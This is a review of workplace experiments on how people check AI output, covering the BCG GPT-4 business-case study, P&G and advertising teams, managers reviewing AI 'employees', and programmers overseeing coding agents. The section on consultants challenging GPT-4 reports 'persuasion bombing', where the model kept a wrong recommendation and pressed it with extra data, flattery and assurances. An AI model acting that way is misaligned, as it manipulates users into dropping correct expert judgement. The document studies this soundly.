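The study of customer-support agents could not show whether they rejected the AI's wrong suggestions. A 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy, avoided this problem by giving consultants a task on which the AI's most plausible answer was wrong. Two later experiments, one at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and one with online advertising teams, measured the quality of people's work with an AI assistant but were not designed to count errors.

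### A business case built to mislead the AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports the BCG experiment, which Dell'Acqua helped design after his study of recruiters. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it.

Each of the 758 consultants did one of two kinds of work. About half developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks that suited OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and got clearly higher marks for quality.

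The other 373 consultants advised a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested the case in advance to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial human guidance. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

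| Consultants | Right brand | Average time | Score for coherence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| With AI | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| With AI and training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI had the same interview notes as those without it, and they did not have to use its answer. Their performance could affect their bonuses, which gave them a reason to try hard. Yet they were about 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to all of them, about 71% of those without training and 60% of those with it caught the error. These are rough estimates, since the researchers scored the final recommendations, and some consultants may have solved the case before asking the AI.

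Complacency from seeing the AI succeed earlier in the experiment cannot explain the result, because the consultants' only earlier task was a similar case that they all did without AI. They may have trusted it because they had used ChatGPT before, or because its answer read well. Some may have skimmed the interviews, while others may have read them and still believed the AI, which would be automation bias. The shorter working times don't prove that consultants skimmed, because AI also speeds up writing.

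The training consisted of videos and documents on how to write good prompts. It slightly improved quality on the shoe tasks, but consultants who received it did worse on the clothing case than those who had AI but no training. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the safest conclusion is that the training did not help people catch the error. The training that led flight simulator students to follow fewer wrong instructions covered commission errors rather than prompting. An employer's AI course probably needs to cover both.

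Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo for coherence, based on how clear, well argued and persuasive it was. Wrong memos written with AI scored about 7, after adjustment for differences between the consultants, while right memos written without AI averaged about 6. A manager who judged memos by the quality of their argument would therefore have tended to prefer these wrong memos to the right ones.

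The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 would fail on it, so the 19-point loss is not an estimate of the harm AI does in ordinary consulting. The result also comes from only one case and the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. A current model might solve the case easily. But newer models still make mistakes, and the experiment shows that skilled people can accept a plausible mistake on familiar work even when they have the evidence against it.

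### What happened when consultants challenged the AI

Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning it. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that researchers, including some from the original team, analysed the chat logs of 72 consultants who did this, covering 4,339 prompts.

When a consultant asked for a justification or disagreed, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support its first recommendation. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could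 overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in, or whether GPT-4 defended its right answers in the same way as its wrong ones. The second point matters because a defence is evidence that an answer is right only if the AI defends right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of an AI's answers are right. If it defends 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, a user who hears a defence should still put the chance that the answer is right at 70%. If it defended only 30% of its wrong answers, that chance would rise to 88%. An AI's response to an objection would also tell the user nothing about whether the answer was right if the AI always defended its answers or always gave way.

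Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used a dated model and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer will defend it, as people do. The model's age is a good reason not to assume that current systems respond this way. His doubt about the answer is less convincing, because more than four-fifths of the consultants without AI chose the brand that the case's designers considered right. His last point suggests that consultants may get something more useful by asking the AI for the strongest evidence against a recommendation than by asking it to justify the recommendation.

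The researchers' advice includes checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral rather than confident answers, and having a separate AI criticise the output. Checking outside the chat, which in this case meant going back to the interview notes, has the firmest basis because it gives the consultant evidence that does not come from the AI being checked.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

The consultants worked alone, and a colleague might have noticed what they missed. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) tested whether AI can provide some of the benefits of a human teammate. The 791 participants, all Procter & Gamble employees, spent a day in 2024 developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from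 research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

Expert evaluators scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which arrangement had produced it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI.

| Arrangement | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
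| One person | 154 | |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. People with AI scored almost the same whether they worked alone or with a colleague. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

The results give some support for replacing the second person with AI to produce good early ideas, but they do not show how this would affect errors. The evaluators had no answer key like the one for the clothing case, because nobody yet knew which product ideas would succeed. They also scored feasibility, which comes closer to checking for mistakes, but they saw only the finished proposals. A high score could mean that participants had rejected the AI's bad suggestions, that the AI had made few, or that the evaluators had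 missed those that remained. The BCG memos show that AI can raise ratings even when the main conclusion is wrong.

The researchers recorded every prompt and reply, so a better test may be possible with the existing data. Specialists could mark the false or unworkable claims in the AI's replies and count how many reached the final proposals. That would give a catch rate for each arrangement with AI and show whether pairs caught more than people working alone.

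Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. The researchers see this as a benefit because AI helped people work outside their own field, but it also means that people put forward ideas they are less able to check. For example, if an AI suggested a toothpaste with an abrasive that reacts with the fluoride, an R&D colleague would probably object, but a marketing specialist working alone may only notice that the proposal sounds more scientific.

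A second person can therefore remove errors even when average quality hardly changes, if they have time to check, which the second crew members in the flight simulator did not. A company could also leave technical checks until later in development. But if it removes the R&D colleague from early work, it needs to know that someone with the same knowledge will see the proposal before it becomes expensive to change.

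The study also found that AI mainly helped people generate better ideas and did less to help them choose the best one. Choosing is closer to catching errors, because it requires seeing what is wrong with an attractive idea.

### Delegation in advertising teams

At Procter & Gamble, the AI answered questions in a chat. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied an AI that could also make changes to the shared work. They recruited 2,234 people online and randomly paired each with another person or an AI. The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The AI could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, as a human partner could.

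| Measure | Human-AI pairs compared with human-human pairs |
|---|---|
| Ads per worker | 50% more |
| Messages sent per person | 62% more |
| Messages about the task | 25% more |
| Social and emotional messages | 18% fewer |
| Work delegated to the partner | 17% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 62% fewer |
| Quality of text | Higher |
| Quality of images | Lower |
| Variety among the ads | Lower |

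People with an AI partner wrote less and gave more instructions. Those who correctly recognised that their partner was an AI delegated more and talked more about the task. Although AI made teams talk less in the experiment described in the section on factory teams, people talked more here, and much of the increase consisted of suggestions, instructions and plans.

People may have edited less because the text needed little correction, as independent raters judged it better, or because they read it less carefully. The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because a well-written ad can still misstate what the report found. The researchers also ran the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Better text brought more clicks and better images lowered the cost of each click, so the two kinds of pair performed similarly overall. Clicks do not reveal factual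 errors either, and a false but striking claim might even attract more clicks.

Errors can also be harder to catch when an AI's outputs are similar. If an AI misreads a report and writes dozens of similar ads from it, the same mistake may appear in all of them. A reviewer then has to compare an ad with the report to catch the mistake, because the ads will agree with one another.

Within human-AI pairs, task-focused messages were associated with better ads and social messages with worse ones. The messages may not have caused the difference, because Ju and Aral randomly assigned the partners but not how people talked to them. Friendly conversation can still help some teams. The paper cites research showing that people admit errors and raise untested ideas more readily when they feel safe with their colleagues. Unlike an AI, a junior employee who suspects that an ad is wrong may need to feel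 safe before speaking up.

### Dividing the work, mixing it or handing it over

In the advertising experiment, delegating more to the AI was associated with better text but not better images. Whether delegation helps seems to depend on how good the AI is at that part of the job. The consultants had to judge for themselves how good GPT-4 was at each part of a case it was likely to get wrong, and nobody told them how to divide the work. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the 244 consultants with AI divided it.

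| Name for the consultants | Share | How they worked | Accuracy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and used AI for selected subtasks | Highest | High |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked back and forth with AI at every stage | Lower | High |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave AI nearly the whole task and changed little | Lower | Lowest |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. A cyborg might have given GPT-4 the data, questioned the result and asked for another version. Self-automators typically copied all the data into a single prompt. About 44% of them, or roughly one in eight of all the consultants with AI, submitted the AI's output unchanged.

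BCG gave all the consultants the same tool, but they created different human-AI designs through how they used it. The centaurs kept an augmentation-style design, while the self-automators adopted a replacement-style one without any manager deciding that they should. The cyborgs fell between the two, deciding what needed doing but letting the AI shape much of how they did it. They often checked the AI's work more actively than the centaurs did, yet some accepted a wrong answer after asking the AI to check itself. How much people interact with the AI is therefore a poor guide to how independent their judgement is.

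The accuracy ranking is useful but limited evidence. The published accounts of the three styles do not give the share of right answers for each, and only about 34 consultants were centaurs. More importantly, consultants chose their own style. Those who were better at business cases may have felt less need for help, and would have been more accurate whichever style they used. A firmer test would randomly assign consultants to the styles, for example by requiring some to finish their own analysis before opening the chat.

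Candelon and colleagues nevertheless recommend the centaur style for high-stakes decisions that require accuracy. This is a sensible precaution because the style resembles designs in which people form a view before seeing the AI's, and its main drawback is that it takes longer. The researchers suggest delegating fully only on routine, low-risk tasks where nobody needs to build skills. They also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned to use AI better and self-automators did neither. A single task of less than an hour can't show lasting changes in skill, but someone who pastes in a case and submits the reply gets little practice at solving it.

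Self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices than in the experiment. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh reports that Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, points out that the consultants were diligent, motivated and knew they were being studied. Employers may find self-automation hard to detect. A record of how often staff accept the AI's output would not distinguish a self-automator who accepted the first draft from a cyborg who accepted the tenth. Even the full chat log would not show whether a person had read the source material, just as the circuit-board inspectors' search times did not show how well they were looking.

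Katherine Kellogg, another of the researchers, suggests letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on the results, so they learn where it fails. She also proposes tools that show how uncertain an answer is, or that ask people a few questions before they start a chat. In a case like the clothing company's, the tool could ask which brand the consultant would choose and which piece of evidence matters most. To answer, the consultant would have to open the interview notes first. This would use up some of the 7 to 11 minutes that AI saved, but the consultant would then have a recommendation to compare with the AI's.

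## Managers who review work by an AI tool or an AI "employee"

The consultants who pasted the clothing case into GPT-4 and submitted its answer chose to work that way. In other workplaces, the employer decides that AI will write the first draft and a manager will approve it. Some employers also give the AI a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would train and manage AI "employees" like human staff, then partly retreated after criticism, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. Giving AI a job title may affect how carefully a manager checks its work.

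### AI agents on the organisation chart

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance, mostly in the United States. Wiles is a business professor at Boston University. Her three co-authors work for the research institute of BCG, the firm whose consultants took part in the GPT-4 experiment.

Of these managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The companies that did so were more often very large, and more often in technology or financial services. About three-quarters of their managers said the company also presents AI as a tool.

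Wiles and colleagues give the example of an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a memo recommending that the company approve, reject or hold the payment. It can also ask for missing documents and schedule routine invoices for the next payment run, but a human manager must approve each payment before any money is sent. This is the same as the replacement-style arrangement in which the invoice software drafts and a clerk approves, except that the agent has a name, a job title and monthly performance reviews.

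### One set of documents, three authors

In January 2026 the researchers asked the same managers to review five documents containing planted errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions and those in finance checked budgets. They had 20 minutes, or four minutes per document if they attempted all five. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

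- an AI tool that the manager had recently started using;
- ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart;
- Alex, a human employee who had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The main measure was an accuracy score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, which is the catch rate. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The score is

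*F1* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

so a manager can't do well by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

The analysis included the 813 of 857 managers who passed an attention check. Among them, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. The researchers then found differences when they looked separately at managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on a chart. In the table, the "AI employee" figures are the averages for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the label.

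| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Agents on the chart: AI tool | Agents on the chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Flags that marked real errors | 70% | 68% | 70% | 62% |
| Managers who requested further review | 46% | 49% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | 57% | 51% | 42% |
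| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

In companies with AI agents on the org chart, labeling the AI an employee lowered managers' accuracy score by about seven points, or 16%. If the documents had contained 100 errors, these figures imply that managers would have flagged 37 errors and about 16 sound passages in the AI tool's drafts, compared with 30 errors and about 18 sound passages in ALEX-3's. Managers reviewing ALEX-3's drafts caught fewer errors but did not flag fewer sound passages, so they had not simply become more lenient.

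Drafts attributed to the human Alex did not produce the same drop. In companies with agents on the org chart, accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher for Alex than for the AI tool, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the result.

The label also mattered less than the difficulty of the task. Even when managers believed they were checking a tool's work, they missed nearly 60% of the errors. Giving managers more than four minutes per document might help them catch more errors than only changing what the software is called.

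### Responsibility without consequences

Wiles and colleagues explain the result by how responsible managers feel for the work. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the draft as their own work, as they would a spreadsheet, and expects to check it. A manager who receives a budget from an employee sees it as someone else's work and the employee as partly to blame for any mistakes. This makes some sense with a human employee, whom an employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss, but an AI system cannot suffer any of these consequences. The researchers use the term "accountability wedge" for this gap between feeling that the system is responsible and the fact that only people can be held responsible.

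One manager said in an interview that when an AI makes mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, another manager had an AI agent named Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles similarly said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who call their spreadsheet Steve may come to believe that Steve made the mistake.

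These managers had full control over whether to approve the drafts, yet they assigned part of the responsibility to software. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control is blamed for a machine's errors.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than it supports the drop in accuracy. The researchers tested whether the label had a different effect in companies with agents on the chart than in companies without them. The published estimates imply p-values of about 0.03 for the accuracy score and 0.004 for requests for further review. The p-values for the responsibility managers assigned to themselves and to the AI are about 0.06 and 0.08, above the usual threshold for significance. Managers also assigned responsibility after they had finished the review, so some may have checked badly for another reason and then shared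 the blame.

Managers may also have reasonably concluded that an AI "employee" would do better work than an AI tool. A tool that someone started using recently deserves more suspicion than an agent that has held a post for six months, and HCAMag reports that managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad agent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers with no bias check less simply because checking takes effort. But if managers had expected better work from ALEX-3, they should have been more confident about approving its drafts, and the label did not reliably raise their confidence. Wiles thinks they felt that checking was no longer their job.

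### Was asking for another review a way to pass the buck?

The rise in requests for further review has drawn as much criticism as the missed errors. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck" and creating work for colleagues. The rules of the experiment suggest a more charitable explanation.

When there was no penalty for requesting a second review, almost everyone did, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. The average manager caught well under half, so most would have gained by requesting one. Managers in companies with agents on the chart made the right choice under this rule about 17 percentage points more often when they believed an AI employee had written the drafts. They had checked the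 drafts less well, but were more likely to get help when they needed it.

Whether more errors would get through in the end depends on the second reviewer. Suppose this reviewer catches 37% of the errors the first manager missed.

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first manager catches | 37% | 30% |
| Errors the first manager misses | 63% | 70% |
| Share of documents that get a second review | 50% | 72% |
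| Errors the second reviewer catches | 63% × 50% × 37% = 12% | 70% × 72% × 37% = 19% |
| Total caught | 49% | 49% |

On these assumptions, the company catches the same number of errors with either label but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 documents. The assumptions are generous, because the errors that one person misses tend to be the hard ones, and a second reviewer may check less carefully after someone else has looked. If so, the extra reviews would not fully make up for the loss.

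### How much weight the result can bear

The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not which companies had put AI on their charts, so some other difference between those companies and the rest might explain why the label mattered there. The researchers tested how often managers used AI, whether they worked in technology, and the size of the company, and none of these produced the same pattern. They did not report a similar test for seniority, although 43% of respondents in companies with agents on the chart were in the lowest of the three management grades, compared with 30% elsewhere.

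The group is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such companies, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 per label. Looking for effects in part of a sample after finding none in the whole is a common source of false results, unless the researchers planned the comparison in advance. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review among the main outcomes but does not mention a comparison based on organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public and may include it. The researchers do give a theoretical reason for the comparison, which is that "AI employee" means more to people who have seen one on a chart.

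The documents were artificial too. A finance manager checking a real budget can ask a colleague about an odd figure, and may lose money or reputation if the figure is wrong.

BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it may gain from research suggesting that they need to redesign how people work with it. Its presentation of the figures therefore deserves scrutiny, though this interest is no reason to dismiss them. According to BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when an AI was described as an employee. The summary does not mention that the March draft found this kind of drop only in companies with AI agents on their organizational chart. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also gives the 18% as a general finding. Krass and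 HCAMag both report that there was no effect on average but a drop in some companies. HCAMag's article covers a version of the paper published in July 2026, which still puts the drop at about 16%.

The Harvard Business Review article also warns that treating AI as an employee can erode trust and professional identity. The evidence for this in the March draft is from the survey, where managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate worried more about their jobs. But when the researchers varied the label at random, it had no reliable effect on that worry.

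The experiment tested what happened when people who already worked alongside AI "employees" read that one had written a document, so it doesn't directly show what would happen if a company adopted such a chart. Measuring that would require comparing similar departments before and after some of them adopted one.

### Accountability in customer service work

If felt responsibility explains the result, directly changing how responsible people feel should also change how well they check. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on this, with 1,370 participants in total. The experiments study AI complacency, which the paper defines as deliberately neglecting to check AI output. This is narrower than automation complacency, which can also come from fading attention.

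In the first experiment, participants played marketing staff who had to accept or reject four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate, and the other two falsely claimed that the shop was open around the clock or that every order shipped free. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager before the posts went out. Others read that they were responsible only for basic checks and that the posts could go straight to the client.

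People who felt less accountable scored higher for complacency, and people with higher scores were more likely to accept the two wrong posts. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the post with false opening hours by about 75%. Complacency made no reliable difference to whether people accepted the accurate posts.

Le and Kunz found the same pattern among 160 people who worked in retail. In a summary of customer reviews, the AI reported that customers liked the range of colours, which no review had mentioned. Industry experience did not reliably affect complacency, although about a quarter of the participants had worked in the industry for more than ten years. A third experiment, with an email that misstated the terms of a car offer, gave similar results.

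These results don't prove that accountability makes people catch errors, for two reasons. First, the researchers randomly assigned people to more or less accountability, but their main analyses seem to use how accountable people said they felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, which was also a concern in the study of pilots. Second, in the first three experiments by Le and Kunz, felt accountability had no reliable link with accepting wrong output except through complacency.

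Besides accountability, the instructions changed how much checking participants were asked to do. Those in the low-accountability groups read that only basic checks were their job. Someone who then glances at a post and approves it has done what the employer asked, so "neglect" is a harsh word for it. The practical lesson may simply be that staff who are told to check lightly will probably do so.

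### Heavy workloads and shared tasks

The fourth experiment also varied workload. Participants checked an AI's report on a customer's refund request. The report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. The refund procedure was either simple or detailed, and participants read that they had either few other requests or several urgent tasks to handle. The table shows how much complacency rose for each one-point drop in felt accountability.

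| | Few other tasks | Several urgent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple procedure | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Detailed procedure | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.37 differs reliably from zero. Feeling unaccountable was clearly linked to complacency when people had both a complicated procedure and a heavy workload, as they do in many back offices. However, participants only read about their other tasks, whereas those in the flight simulators had to do them, and feeling accountable does not give people more time to do other tasks.

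In the fifth experiment, participants scheduled appointments with an AI assistant, either independently or as part of a task that depended on colleagues. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output, and the link was stronger when the task was shared. Le and Kunz suggest that people on a shared task expect someone else to look after quality, much as in social loafing. This adds to the case for making one person responsible for each check, though people who are willing to check may still miss errors.

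A manager's review can therefore strengthen or weaken accountability. In the first experiment, it helped make participants feel accountable because they would have to explain their decisions. In the experiment with ALEX-3, managers could hand a document to another reviewer without explaining anything. An employer that adds a second review could have the second reviewer ask the first what they checked and why they approved the work.

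### Answering for results or for procedure

In the last experiment, participants used AI to resolve a warranty claim and read that their employer would judge them either on the result or on how they carried out the process. More complacent participants tended to trust wrong AI output more, which leads to commission errors. This link was weaker among those judged on the result.

Le and Kunz argue that people who are held accountable for following a procedure can mistake completing its steps for checking the content. Bainbridge raised the same objection to written logs. For example, an invoice clerk might tick "compared with purchase order" on every draft and still miss a changed bank account.

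But accountability for results has the weakness Bastani and Cachon described: when an AI is reliable, people who approve everything get good results too. *Delegation and Verification under AI* similarly concludes that when institutions judge workers by outcomes, some workers will rationally delegate too much and check too little. In its model, tiny differences in how well people can verify AI output lead to sharply different behaviour, so two clerks of nearly equal skill might check very different amounts.

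Judging people by how many planted errors they catch would avoid part of this problem, but Le and Kunz did not test this.

### Naming a person who answers for the AI

Researchers' advice to employers differs less than their headlines suggest. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating AI agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability, and making people responsible for oversight. Wiles and colleagues want companies to name a human owner for each agent, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and keep reviewers from requesting further review instead of checking carefully. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies may still name their AI systems or put them on the organization chart, as long as they manage the effect on everyone else.

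None of these studies tested whether naming an owner works. In the experiment, ALEX-3 already reported to the manager, yet managers whose companies listed AI agents on the org chart still assigned 27% of the responsibility to ALEX-3. A reporting line is evidently not enough to make managers feel fully responsible. A stronger approach would be to put the owner's name on each document, with a statement that this person answers for its contents. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same drafts from ALEX-3, one with the statement and one without, and comparing the share of errors each group catches.

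The owner would also need enough time to do the job. An AI agent can draft hundreds of payment memos a day, but a manager who spends four minutes on each could read only about 120 in an eight-hour day. Naming that manager as the owner of the unread memos would settle who is blamed for errors in them, but it wouldn't make those errors more likely to be caught.

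## Programmers who oversee coding agents

Programmers already have the same problem as the manager with hundreds of payment memos. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal, such as adding refunds to a billing program, then plans the work, edits the files and runs the program itself. In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to company figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, which someone normally reviews before merging it into the main version.

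### From suggested lines to finished changes

Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. This was an augmentation-style design, because the programmer was already thinking about that part of the program and could reject a bad line before writing the next one. An agent hands over a finished change, sometimes spread across many files. That is closer to a replacement-style design, because the programmer's main job is now to direct and check. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), a user study comparing the two kinds of tool, found that agents could affect productivity substantially but cautioned against immediately adopting the tools of the time because of weaknesses in the user experience.

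In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 developers described how they oversee agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer had spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size, because they first had to understand the code the agent had written.

A person can step in at several points:

| Point | What the person can do | Weakness |
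|---|---|---|
| Settings | Limit what the agent may change or delete | Some people keep the defaults |
| Plan | Correct the approach before any code exists | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Permission requests | Allow or refuse a single command | People approve out of habit |
| Tests | Run the program on inputs with known answers | Tests cover only the cases someone thought of |
| Code review | Read the change before merging it | The reader did not write it, and there may be a lot of it |
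| Release | Introduce the change gradually and reverse it if it fails | Some users meet the error first |

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, which it finished quickly, and then reviewed the result. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

To save time, the programmers took shortcuts, such as treating a good plan as a sign of good code, or passed tests as proof that the code was right. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Interviews can't measure how many errors programmers miss as a result, but an experiment published in October 2026 gives some idea.

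### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks. Each task required them to get an agent to write one function, such as one that added up gym members' charges or built class registers. Participants could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

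Two of the six tasks began with correct code. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The remaining two contained a silent defect, a mistake the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower after a miss than after a catch, so asking programmers whether they were sure would have revealed very little about whether they had caught the defect.

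Asking people how thorough they had been was more informative. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, since people who generally claimed to be thorough did not check more than others.

Some defects were much harder to fix than others. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that mishandled refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one.

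### Where the checking failed

The billing task shows how many steps it can take to catch and fix an error. The function should have subtracted refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A test with a cancelled charge would check a real requirement, but not the one the function violated. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would expose the defect, because the total should be zero and the function would return 50. The participant would still have to notice that 50 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

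Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Where the checking ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A test of a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| A recognised defect, which the participant did not manage to fix | 4 |
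| A fixed defect | 28 |

In 65 tasks people did more than the required check, so telling them to "check the code" would have changed little. More than half of the misses came from checks that were too general, many of which amounted to asking the agent to look again. One participant copied the task instructions into the chat and told the agent to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide which cases were unusual. An agent that misread the requirement the first time may well do so again.

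Knowing how to program helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's view that people need to know how to do a task to check it well.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate good checking from bad, so employers cannot easily use them to monitor how well programmers check.

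### A better second round

After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. In the next three tasks, the catch rate for silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Participants made extra checks about as often as before (in 92% and 91% of tasks), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%.

People may have learned from the feedback to choose better tests and read the results more carefully. They may also have learned from it that the study contained traps, as one participant said they had suspected. Each person did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so some may have guessed when the next silent defect was due. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't separate these explanations from improvement through ordinary practice.

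Seeing the agent fail may also have briefly sharpened people's attention. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success was enough to restore people's trust, but stress that this is not conclusive.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, and a brief boost from seeing a failure does not fully explain the results. Participants who encountered the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time, so the rate should have fallen back to about 39% when the boost faded, not to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably accounts for part of the gap.

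The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, and 23 rated themselves as intermediate programmers. One said the tasks felt too unimportant to be worth much effort. Professionals who know their own program well might do better, though a real change can be far longer than one function. Nobody wrote these functions unaided, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistakes themselves.

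### AI for single steps and for whole tasks

Checking an AI's work can take as much time as the AI saved. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The freelancers could use any tools, and software recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements.

People who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, while people who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower than those who used none.

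The recordings suggest that people who used AI for whole tasks spent their time communicating with it, finding files, reviewing what it had made and debugging its programs, instead of building something themselves. Only 40% of their workflow matched that of people without AI. People who used AI for a step, such as asking for design ideas, otherwise worked much as usual. About 77% of their workflow matched that of people without AI, close to the 84% match within the group without AI.

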